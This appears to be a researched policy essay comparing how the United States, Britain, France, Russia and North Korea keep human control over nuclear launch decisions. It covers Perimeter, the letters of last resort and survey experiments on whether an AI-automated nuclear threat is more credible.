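The president alone can order the launch of an American nuclear missile, although two officers must act together to carry out the order. Speaking for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat*, Drozdenko (2022) called for an end to this sole authority. On this view, accountability is already weak, even without AI. The president may have only minutes to decide, and advisers can object to a lawful order but cannot veto it. A president who was reckless, ill or badly informed would still be the human in the loop. Holding the president to account afterwards, through Congress or an election, would mean little if the country had been destroyed.

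The best reply is that with a single decider, nobody could dispute who had ordered an American strike, whereas members of a committee could each claim to have followed the others. Clear authority also makes it harder for a software recommendation to become a decision by default. Other people are still involved in the preparation, as lawyers review the war plans and the defense secretary approves them in peacetime.

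This reply settles who must answer for the order, but not whether that person had a fair chance to get it right. If a faulty program had labelled satellite fragments as missiles, the president could truthfully say that every display had shown missiles. The contractor, the testers and the officers who trusted the result would share responsibility for the error.

Requiring a second person's consent would not solve that problem either. It would protect against a rash president with good information, but two careful people looking at the same false display would probably make the same mistake. Whoever decides, whether one person or several, would need an independent source of data.

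The usual argument against requiring consent is that it would slow the decision. That argument is strongest for launch under attack, where another phone call could use up much of the president's seven minutes, but weak for a limited first strike, which leaders could discuss for hours. The Pentagon itself believes the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, which undercuts the case for leaving every nuclear decision to one person.

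## Britain and France: political control of small forces at sea

Britain and France also leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to one person, and neither has promised not to use them first. But they have no missiles in silos, and most of their warheads are meant for submarines, which an enemy would have to find before it could destroy them. A leader in London or Paris who receives a warning of attack can therefore wait to see whether it is true.

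The figures below come from the UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* of France, the UK Ministry of Defence's guide *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026), and the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' guide *La dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026).

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | 4, at least one always on patrol | 4, at least one always on patrol |
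| Other nuclear forces | None of its own | Rafale aircraft with nuclear missiles, at air bases and, if the president orders it, on the aircraft carrier |
| Warheads | Ceiling of 260 | About 290 before the increase ordered in March 2026 |

About 240 of the French warheads were for submarine missiles and 50 for aircraft. The 2026 increase is France's first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, and France no longer publishes any figures.

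### Why neither has to fire on warning

Launching on warning would barely be possible for Britain or France. Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic, is about 1,400 kilometres from both London and Paris, a distance an ideal ballistic missile would cover in about nine and a half minutes. In Blair's timetable, the United States needs ten minutes to launch its first silo missile, even if the president is already on the line and takes no time to think.

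Submarines make such speed unnecessary. In its draft report, the UK Government states that the boats on patrol are at "several days' notice to fire" and that Britain has not aimed its missiles at any state since 1994. It presents both measures as ways to allow more time for a decision. Outsiders cannot check the notice period, and a prime minister could shorten it in a crisis without telling anyone.

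The evidence for France is less consistent. The Arms Control Association says France has also extended the time it needs to launch to several days. But France's 2025 strategic review, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), describes forces able to inflict unacceptable damage "at any time", with crews who "do not train to be ready: they are ready". The official text is the safer guide, so a French president can probably launch quickly, though there is no need to do so.

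France is nevertheless investing in early warning through JEWEL, a programme it is developing with European partners to detect missiles from space. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces describes its purpose as detecting conventional ballistic missiles and helping to intercept them, which is unrelated to launching under attack. The sensors would also detect a nuclear missile, but as long as the submarines are safe, a false alarm would not force the president to choose between firing and losing the arsenal.

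Both countries therefore depend on their submarines staying hidden, and Britain is more exposed than France if they are found. If an opponent has a 5% chance of finding and following any given boat, then with one boat at sea there is a 5% chance that the whole force on patrol is at risk. With two, the chance falls to 0.25%, but only if the searches succeed or fail independently, and a new detection method would probably work against both. The French government argues in its review that having aircraft as well protects it against a breakthrough in submarine detection, whereas Britain has no second system of its own. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* questions whether a single submarine on patrol, a posture designed for the calmer decades after the Cold War, is still enough.

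### Minimum forces without no first use

Britain calls its force a "minimum, credible, independent" deterrent, and France calls its principle "strict sufficiency". Both terms concern how many weapons a state keeps, which is a separate choice from whether to pledge no first use. China and India combine small forces with a no-first-use pledge. Britain and France also keep small forces but would consider using them first in extreme circumstances of self-defence, which for Britain include the defence of its NATO allies.

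A small force limits what first use could achieve. The UK Ministry of Defence says Russia has more than 4,000 available warheads, far too many for Britain or France to destroy in a first strike. They therefore threaten punishment instead, which they can carry out against fixed targets. Neither country needs constant data on the positions of Russian missile trucks to make that threat believable, so one of the strongest American reasons for wanting AI does not apply to them.

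France has also said more than Britain about how it might begin using nuclear weapons. If an enemy misjudged France's vital interests and attacked them, the president could order a single nuclear warning strike, never to be repeated, to show that the conflict had changed in nature and make the enemy stop. President Emmanuel Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, rejected a graduated nuclear response beyond that. The president thus has far fewer plans to compare than an American counterpart, but the choice might be harder, because a warning strike that is too weak may not impress the enemy and one that is too destructive may bring nuclear retaliation. A program that claimed to predict the enemy's reaction would be tempting, even though no country has ever carried out such a strike.

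The decision would probably come after days or weeks of conventional war, so there should be time to question a program's forecast. But as in Pakistan and the United States, much of the evidence about whether vital interests were at stake would come from ordinary military intelligence, which a pledge about nuclear command may not cover.

France's minimum arsenal, like China's, can change in size. The French government maintains that the size depends only on what is needed to inflict unacceptable damage, not on other states' offensive forces. Macron justified the increase by pointing to better missile defences, new regional powers and the possibility of adversaries acting together.

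### One person in charge

Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and only the president can order the use of French ones. The French president also sets the doctrine and the size of the forces, and can change their alert level openly or in secret.

The French prime minister has a separate task called governmental control. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, this covers the integrity of the nuclear forces, their use in line with the president's directives, and the order to engage them. The prime minister guarantees to the president that the weapons will be available and that nobody else can use them. This gives the prime minister a legal duty to check the system that carries the president's order, but no veto over a launch. If AI entered that system, these checks would be an obvious place to examine it. The ministry's account does not mention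 AI.

French aircraft also let the president act without committing to a strike. They can disperse, load their missiles and take off, and the president can recall them at any time before the order to engage.

Both countries need a plan for the death of the leader, and Britain's is better known. Under Article 7 of the French constitution, the president of the Senate takes over if the presidency falls vacant, and the government takes over if the president of the Senate cannot. These offices are all in Paris, so one attack could kill everyone in the line of succession, and the article does not specify which member of the government would give a nuclear order.

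### The letters of last resort

On taking office, a British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines. Each letter is kept in a safe on board, and the commander is to open it only if an attack has destroyed the government and left no one with authority to decide. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. The historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed former prime ministers and officials, describes the usual choices as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, or putting the submarine under an ally's command.

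Partly because of the letters, a strike on London would not prevent retaliation, so a prime minister has no need to fire before the missiles arrive. For the letters to work, a crew must already have everything it needs to fire, because no code or message would come from London. Britain therefore relies more on its crews as a safeguard than the United States does with its missiles, whose locks open only with a code from outside.

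Whether the letters count as human control is debatable. A person makes the decision when writing the letter, with more time and calm than an American president would have during an attack. The crew then has to open the letter and carry out the decision, so no machine can launch the missiles by itself.

But the prime minister writes the letter without knowing who will attack, whether the attack will be deliberate or a mistake, whether the war will already be over, or how many people a reply would kill. No one can correct the letter afterwards or hold its author to account. Like a line in a computer program, an instruction to retaliate if the government is destroyed ties an action to a condition and leaves someone else to establish whether the condition holds.

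The commander of a British submarine must judge whether missed broadcasts mean an attack on Britain or a fault. A submarine on patrol listens but avoids transmitting, because a signal could give away its position. Suppose ordinary faults cause it to miss one scheduled broadcast in 100. If the faults were independent, the chance of missing three in a row would be one in a million. But a broken aerial could block all three, so listening longer on the same equipment would prove little. Checking another source gives better evidence, and Hennessy reports that one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Because the submarine is hidden, the commander can keep checking for days.

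If software did this job instead, and fired when its tests showed that the government was gone, the prime minister's decision would be the same, but nobody who knew the current facts could refuse to carry it out. The letters are therefore a form of human control because of the commander and crew rather than the prime minister's signature. The commander and crew could recognise a situation that the prime minister had not foreseen, which an automatic system for retaliating after the loss of a leadership could not be trusted to do.

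### The two pledges of 2022

Britain made the earliest national pledge listed by the Arms Control Association. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it does not rule out such use. The government also urged other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments.

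Because the pledge specifies "political" control, it requires control by an elected leader, not just a human in the loop. A general acting alone would not satisfy it. The prime minister's letters fit the pledge if they contain a clear order. If a prime minister instead writes that the commander should use personal judgement, a human still makes the decision, but it is hard to call that political control. In that case, the arrangement cannot deliver political control "at all times".

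The British pledge covers only "our nuclear weapons", which also leaves out American bombs carried by British aircraft. Britain is buying at least 12 F-35As for NATO's nuclear mission, and its pilots could carry these bombs in a crisis. The bombs would stay under American control, so the American pledge would apply to them.

In the same strategy, the Ministry of Defence expected new technologies to "compress decision times dramatically" and often to require "responses at machine speed". This prediction was about warfare in general, and a submarine at several days' notice is an exception. Saltini (2023) found in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* that the British government insists on political control in its official papers but does not explore how AI might enter nuclear weapons systems. The government does value AI for nuclear-related intelligence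 and surveillance, where it could influence a prime minister's decision.

Two months later, in a joint working paper for the NPT review conference, Britain, France and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon adopted much of this wording in its posture review that October, and all three states endorsed it again in the 2024 REAIM Blueprint.

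"Sovereign decisions" means that each state decides for itself. France insists on this most strongly and takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning. Britain assigns its force to the defence of NATO but decides for itself whether to use it. The phrase also avoids naming an office, which is useful in a text shared by two presidents and a prime minister. It covers more than the posture review's "decisions by the President", since a British commander acting on the prime minister's letter would also be carrying out a sovereign decision.

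For a submarine, the actions critical to informing a decision would include establishing who had attacked and, in the last resort, whether the government still existed. A program could assist the commander by reporting that all British broadcasts had ended, but under the working paper a person would have to control that judgement. The actions critical to executing a decision include sending the order, checking it and turning the keys, and must also include choosing the targets, because British missiles are not aimed at anyone in peacetime. The three governments have not published a list of critical actions, so these examples are inferred from the paper's wording.

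### What later documents changed

No later British or French document clearly widens or withdraws the commitments of 2022. France's national report for the 2026 review conference cites the working paper in a section titled "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use", as the Arms Control Association notes. France thus places AI under the question of who controls the weapons, which is how it usually discusses nuclear command. By citing the paper, France also maintains the commitment in its own name, though the reference adds no detail on warning or planning.

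Macron's speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026 made large changes to French nuclear policy but did not mention AI. He ordered more warheads and announced "forward deterrence", under which French nuclear-capable aircraft could temporarily deploy to allied countries. He said that France would not share the final decision, its planning or its execution. He was addressing allies who might want a say, so this was not a new pledge about AI. Even so, a president who guards the decision this closely is unlikely to delegate it to a machine.

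Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 also leaves the policy on human control unchanged. Its nuclear chapter, as excerpted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, does not mention AI and states that "UK nuclear policy remains unchanged". It promises that "political control is maintained at all times", which is the 2022 pledge without the word "human". The phrase comes from a sentence explaining why only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, so the omission does not indicate a retreat from the pledge. The Ministry of Defence's guide of August 2026 does not discuss AI either.

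In February 2026 the government published its final report for the review conference. Doughty (2026), the minister who presented it to Parliament, listed "advances in disruptive technologies" among the causes of sharper nuclear risks, but announced no new commitment on AI. A month later, speakers at a parliamentary forum summarised by British Pugwash (2026) suggested that Britain could support work on human control over nuclear operations. Britain was then chairing the regular talks among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. It supports the principle of human control, but had already joined France in voting against the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

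### Vague about when, clear about who

Both governments are deliberately ambiguous about what would lead them to use nuclear weapons. Macron said that France's red lines "cannot be" clear. If France announced that it would respond to the seizure of one territory but not another, an aggressor would know which one it could seize without a response. Britain also does not disclose how, or on what scale, it might respond.

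An enemy who knows that the French president decides alone still does not know what the president would do. Being clear about who decides also helps deterrence, because the enemy cannot hope to block a decision by frightening an ally or dividing a committee. It reassures other states that no officer or computer can start a nuclear war alone. The drawback is that the enemy knows whom to kill first, which is why a small force needs a designated successor or a letter of instructions. The letters add some ambiguity, so even a prime minister who orders no retaliation leaves deterrence intact as long as nobody else knows.

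Ambiguity is also a practical reason to keep the decision human. A president can leave the threshold for nuclear use undecided until a crisis. Engineers building an automatic trigger would have to set that threshold in advance, either in a written rule or through a model's training examples, and a spy could steal the rule or the model.

The two policies conflict over the stages before the decision. If Britain published a list of the reports that people must check and a prime minister must see, an enemy would learn which reports to falsify and which events the British government takes most seriously. Both governments therefore have a reason to leave "critical to informing" unexplained. They could still describe how people check the software without revealing what would make a leader fire.

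## Russia and North Korea: retaliation if the leadership is destroyed

A first strike may prevent retaliation without destroying many weapons if it kills the few people who can order a launch. Russia and North Korea both plan for such a decapitation strike, and neither wants to rely on a sealed letter, as Britain does. Press (2019) argues in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that vulnerable command systems can contribute to instability because governments may take risky steps to protect their arsenals.

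### The Soviet fear of decapitation

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American Pershing missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes, David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet response, said in a 2009 Daily Kos interview.

General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described how little time Soviet leaders would have to respond to an attack in a 1992 interview included in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Satellites would detect an intercontinental attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet command would wait for radar to confirm it, which left 14 minutes. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, they could still fire with almost three minutes to spare, because the order would take 13 seconds to reach the launch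 sites and the missiles would take a minute to get ready. Ten minutes of deliberation would take up the entire flight time of a Pershing missile.

Korobushin said that his aim had been to fire as soon as an enemy launch was detected. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the Soviet government considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it and chose to ride out an attack. The two accounts are compatible because Korobushin was describing what the equipment could do, and Podvig agrees that it could have supported a launch on warning. But a state that plans to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil before retaliating has to expect one of the first to kill its leaders.

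### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to allow retaliation if its leadership was destroyed. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). No official description is public, so the sequence below comes from former officers, designers and the analysts who interviewed them.

In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military high command, set up a conference call that probably had to include the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they used terminals known as nuclear suitcases to send a preliminary command. This opened the channels for a launch order and authorised at least one reserve command post to issue that order later, under set conditions. Because the preliminary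 command launched nothing, leaders could send it on an alarm they did not fully trust. Blair (1993) writes in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the General Staff alone handled the activation and sent part of the unlocking codes to a radio station near Moscow. Podvig holds that the political leadership had to authorise it.

The reserve post then needed evidence of nuclear explosions. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said he and his staff had designed the sensors, listed instruments for detecting seismic shock, light and radiation. These detect explosions that have already happened, so the sunlight on clouds that caused the 1983 satellite alarm could not have met this condition.

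Besides confirming explosions, the post had to establish that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. As long as either was still in contact, the decision remained with them. But lost contact is weak evidence that the leadership is dead, since a damaged cable or jamming can also cause it.

If both conditions were met, responsibility passed to the people on duty. Hoffman describes three or four officers in a concrete globe deep underground.

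The last step used command rockets, which carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. According to missilery.info, the first flew on 26 December 1979 and rose to about 4,000 kilometres. From that height, a transmitter is above the horizon for receivers up to roughly 5,800 kilometres away, so one rocket could transmit to missile fields across a large part of the country even if every ground link had failed. The signal went directly to individual silos, bypassing the commanders in between.

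A test on 13 November 1984 showed that this relay worked. As Blair reconstructs it, the General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow, which transmitted a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence had noticed only two missile launches 40 minutes apart. The test is good evidence that missiles could fire without their local crews, but it does not show whether officers at the radio station had to make a decision first.

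### Whether the crew was always required

The witnesses contradict each other on this point. The table adds two more accounts. One is from General Andrian Danilevich, as summarised in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). The other is from Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped to perfect Perimeter and spoke to Thompson (2009).

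| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | An automatic trigger is in place, is switched on only in a crisis and needs nobody to push a button |
| Surikov | Designer of the sensor trigger | The military chief rejected the trigger and nobody ever built it into the system |
| Danilevich | Adviser to the chief of the General Staff | The military explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped |
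| Yarynich | Officer who worked on Perimeter | The high command rejected fully automatic designs, and the bunker crew "can" launch |
| Blair's sources | Designers and operators, with US officials confirming key details | A small team carries out mechanical steps and the rest is automatic |

Korobushin is the main source for the claim that a trigger with no human in the loop existed, but Surikov told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then chief of the General Staff, had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's own recommendation. Both interview records come from notes rather than recordings, so a misunderstanding is possible. Korobushin may also have described the design as if it were the finished system.

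Podvig cites Soviet papers from the 1980s showing that the system never operated fully automatically. The papers discuss switching on such a mode during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary about it, but the idea did not win enough support from the leadership. Most likely, the sensors informed a crew, which had to act before anything was launched.

That would put a human in the loop, but Podvig considers the crew's freedom of action unknown. Yarynich stressed the word "can", which suggests that the officers were allowed to refuse, while Blair's phrase "mechanical procedures" suggests that they were there to operate equipment. Thompson pointed out that a soldier alone in a bunker, with the sensors triggered and a checklist to follow, might launch anyway. The officers would also be relying on the same evidence as an automatic trigger, from instruments and dead phone lines. They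 could add only their knowledge of the days before and a sense that something did not fit. Petrov had roughly the same to go on, though he could at least ask whether radar had confirmed the launch.

Like Britain's letters of last resort, Perimeter could also have made war less likely. A Soviet leader who had sent the preliminary command could have waited before launching, because destroying the Kremlin with the first warhead would not have prevented retaliation.

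### Perimeter today and the 2024 doctrine

Perimeter still exists. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, told a Russian weekly that it "is functioning, and it is even improved", in a translation by Russian Defense Policy. He added that by the time it was needed, Russia could launch only its surviving missiles. One regiment, at Yurya, operates command missiles without warheads and received a new type in 2022. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the present crew has the same role as the Soviet one, or whether anyone has added machine learning to the original rule-based system.

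Russia's current doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. It also allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, or an attack on state or military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Those sites would include the command posts that Perimeter is meant to back up. If an attacker tried to disable these posts with conventional missiles, surviving leaders could therefore order a nuclear reply under the doctrine.

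Two other conditions allow nuclear use on warning of an attack. The 2020 version already allowed it if Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were heading for its territory or its allies. The 2024 text adds reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which includes aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. Radar cannot show which of them carry nuclear warheads. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without a nuclear reply, so the clause permits a nuclear response but does not require one.

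Russia's published doctrine now allows it to launch before an attack lands, which would make Perimeter unnecessary in most cases because the leaders would still be alive to give the order. Podvig doubts that the practice has changed. The wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain of the response, and the reasons that led Soviet planners to wait for an attack to land still hold. If Podvig is right, Perimeter remains important, and Russian leaders depend less on warning software than the doctrine implies.

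### Russia's words on human control

Russia's first relevant statement, from December 2024, was a submission to the UN on military AI in general. In the Arms Control Association's unofficial translation, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But it opposed writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, because international law does not define them.

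The objection is partly fair, but Russia offered several ways to exercise control instead of one stricter definition. Saltini notes that Russia links AI progress to its sovereignty and standing in the world, which helps explain why it would resist a common standard.

Russia made its pledge on nuclear weapons in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference. In the same unofficial translation, it undertakes "on an ongoing basis" to give people's involvement and judgement a "decisive role" in "the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. That field is broader than the decision to use the weapons and could include warning and planning, but a "decisive role" does not require a person at every stage.

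Perimeter would satisfy this wording if its crew may refuse to launch. If the crew had to launch once the conditions were met, humans would be involved but would exercise hardly any judgement. Russia could then argue that the leaders had exercised the decisive judgement earlier, when they sent the preliminary command. It could even stretch that argument to cover a sensor trigger that a president had switched on, although the phrase "on an ongoing basis" counts against it. In all these cases, oversight by the highest leaders would have ended by the time Perimeter was used, because their loss is one of the conditions for using it.

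Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes on a research paper, attributes a distinction between "automated" and "automatic" delivery of orders to General Sergei Karakayev, who commands Russia's missile forces. Automated delivery needs human input, and automatic delivery does not. He reportedly called the Russian system automated and rejected the idea that AI would replace the crews on duty. Second-hand notes are weak evidence, but the distinction matches what Yarynich said about Perimeter. It applies to the delivery of orders, so software could still shape the warning behind an order.

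### North Korea's law of September 2022

North Korea has much less time to respond. Pyongyang is only about 195 kilometres from Seoul, and by the formula used above for India and Pakistan, an ideal ballistic missile would cover that distance in a little over three minutes. The missile need not be nuclear, since South Korea's Kill Chain strategy calls for conventional strikes on the North's missiles and leaders if a Northern attack seems imminent. The South and the United States have practised decapitation strikes in joint exercises.

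In September 2022 North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un "monolithic command" of the country's nuclear forces and all decisive powers over them. According to APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the law also creates a command organisation to assist Kim, but its role will probably be nominal.

The law lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea's Kim Jong Un vows to never give up nuclear weapons*, three concern attacks that have happened or are imminent, including attacks on the leadership or on important strategic targets. SpaceWar quotes the law as covering a "nuclear or non-nuclear" attack on the leadership. The other two situations are a need to prevent a war from spreading or dragging on, and a catastrophic crisis that threatens the existence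 of the state. These conditions are broad enough to let Kim strike first in almost any serious war. Korea Economic Institute's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* describes this as a shift from treating nuclear weapons as a last resort to possibly using them first in a conventional war.

Under a separate clause of North Korea's nuclear law, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces places the nuclear command system "in danger". According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", and the clause is a warning that killing Kim would not remove the nuclear threat.

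In 2023 the Supreme People's Assembly also wrote the build-up of nuclear forces into the constitution. North Korea's closest equivalent to a pledge on human control is the rule that Kim decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the clause on automatic strikes is an exception to that rule.

### Why "automatic" probably means standing orders

The clause does not mention a computer, and a plan decided in advance can be a standing order for officers to fire at specified targets if headquarters comes under attack or stops answering. That would be pre-delegation, and "automatically" would mean that the officers need no further order from Kim. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* considered this possibility and warned that delegating launch authority in a crisis could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation.

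North Korea's equipment also suggests that retaliation would depend on people. Most of its missiles travel on trucks. Crews have to drive the trucks out of shelters, raise the missiles and, in some cases, fuel them. A sensor could send these crews a signal, but they would still have to prepare the missiles. A system that launched without crews would need missiles standing ready, and those would be easy to find and destroy.

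There is an argument for the opposite reading, because a dictator who fears a coup has good reason not to give generals the means to launch on their own, and a machine cannot plot against him. North Korea could also use both a machine and officers. A device would release the launch codes when contact with the leadership is lost, and officers would then decide whether to launch or follow orders to do so. Nothing public shows that such a device exists.

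North Korea's condition for retaliation is far looser than Perimeter's, whether a person or a machine acts on it. The Soviet reserve post needed signs of nuclear explosions and the loss of two separate authorities. North Korea requires only that an attack endanger the command system. A conventional missile strike on a communications centre could meet that condition, and a cyberattack might too, even if Kim was alive and did not want to use nuclear weapons. An officer ordered to act "immediately" would have no time to check Kim's condition or intentions.

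### A machine, an officer or time to wait

An automatic trigger is the surest way to retaliate, because it cannot hesitate, desert or die in its bunker. Its weakness is that one event can satisfy several tests at once. Suppose that in a conventional war there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of an event that meets every condition by mistake, such as a strike on the main command post that the sensors misread as nuclear. Over 30 days, the chance of a mistaken launch would be

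1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

If an officer has to approve the launch and recognises nine out of ten such mistakes, the risk falls to about 0.3%. Even if the officer also held back in one real attack out of ten, few attackers would risk their country on a one-in-ten chance of escaping retaliation. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a state can greatly reduce the risk of an accidental launch by accepting slightly less certain retaliation. The Soviet high command apparently made a similar judgement when it rejected the automatic designs. The benefit disappears if standing orders don't allow the officer to act on doubts, so the wording of those orders matters as much as having an officer there.

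Standing orders have dangers that a machine does not. An officer who has everything needed for a launch could misuse it, and one who is cut off may act on rumours. Like North Korea, the United States has accepted these dangers. Blair writes that American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions, at least from the 1950s to the mid-1980s.

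Forces that can survive an attack remove much of the need for either arrangement. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recommend strengthening such forces because states that fear decapitation have the most to gain from automation, whatever effect an automated threat might have on their opponents. Russia already has such forces. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document cited by Podvig, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A Russian successor could take hours to establish what had happened and still have the means to retaliate.

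But surviving missiles are useless unless someone with the authority to fire them also survives. Russia can spread that authority across reserve command posts and a chain of command that has practised for decades. North Korea could hide more launchers and bury more cables, but to be able to wait, Kim would also have to name someone who could decide in his place. That person would be a potential rival while Kim lived.

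## Whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. The strongest argument against keeping a human in control, however, applies while the leaders are alive. A state that uses nuclear weapons against an opponent able to reply in kind will probably be destroyed, so the opponent can expect a sane leader to back down at the last moment, however fierce the threat. A leader who has irrevocably handed the launch to a machine cannot back down. The opponent then has to take the threat seriously and may give way, in which case the machine never fires.

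### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled thinking of the underlying idea in graduate school: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) applied this to nuclear war. He imagined a small box with a roulette wheel inside that had a fixed chance each day of setting off a total war. Its owner would show the Russians that the box would run until they met his demands, and that he could do nothing to stop it. He would not have to persuade anyone that he would choose war, because the box could start one without any further decision from him.

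Schelling wanted a threat to carry only a small risk of all-out war. He wrote that irreversibly starting a disaster that is certain and shared "is no good", since the other side needs time to comply. A small risk also protects against misjudgement. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, perhaps because it cannot stop its own forces, the odds are still nineteen to one that both survive, whereas a machine certain to fire would start the war.

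Schelling thought a state could create this risk without a machine. Accidents, panic and false alarms become more likely in a crisis, so an aggressor has to consider that war could start without anyone deciding to start it. He saw Western troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off general war. But a state cannot raise the risk just by announcing that its readiness for all-out war has gone from 2% to 7%. It has to do something that makes both sides less sure they can keep control.

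In 1960 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer that would automatically destroy the earth if the United States were attacked. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he meant to ridicule the belief that any nuclear war would be instant and unstoppable. A Hudson Institute paper lists the six qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. An automatic trigger is inexorable because nobody can control it, so it cannot have all six.

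### What automation gains and what it costs

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a state would gain 5 by seizing a piece of territory and lose 100 if the defender struck it with nuclear weapons. If it puts the chance of a strike at p, it can expect

5 − 100p

and it is deterred only if p is above 5%. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that a human leader would strike, it expects to gain 3 and attacks. If automation raises that chance to 20%, it expects to lose 15 and stays at home.

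The machine is also dangerous when nobody is attacking. With a 1% chance each year of a false trigger, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If the defender would also lose 100 in the resulting war, its expected loss from having the system is 9.6 over the decade. Even if an attack were certain without the system, the system would be worth having only if it prevented a loss that the defender rates above 9.6.

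Switching the machine on only in a crisis would be much safer if the rate of false triggers stayed the same, since 30 days would add less than a 0.1% chance of one. But a crisis brings more exercises, dispersals and jamming for the sensors to misread. If the chance of a false trigger rose to 1% a day, 30 days would add a 26% chance.

A state would do best if everyone believed it had an automatic trigger but it had never built one, because the belief is enough to deter and only a real trigger can cause an accident. An opponent who realizes this has reason to doubt that the trigger exists, so the assumed rise from 2% to 20% is the weakest step in the example.

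### The Estonia experiment

That step can't be tested against history, because no state is known to have tried to coerce another with an automated nuclear threat. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) therefore tested it with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

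In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he also announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, they add that the system is on. For the second and third studies, the researchers removed the sentences stating that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override.

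| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of a Russian strike if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
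| Effect on the perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, the share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%, but between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it.

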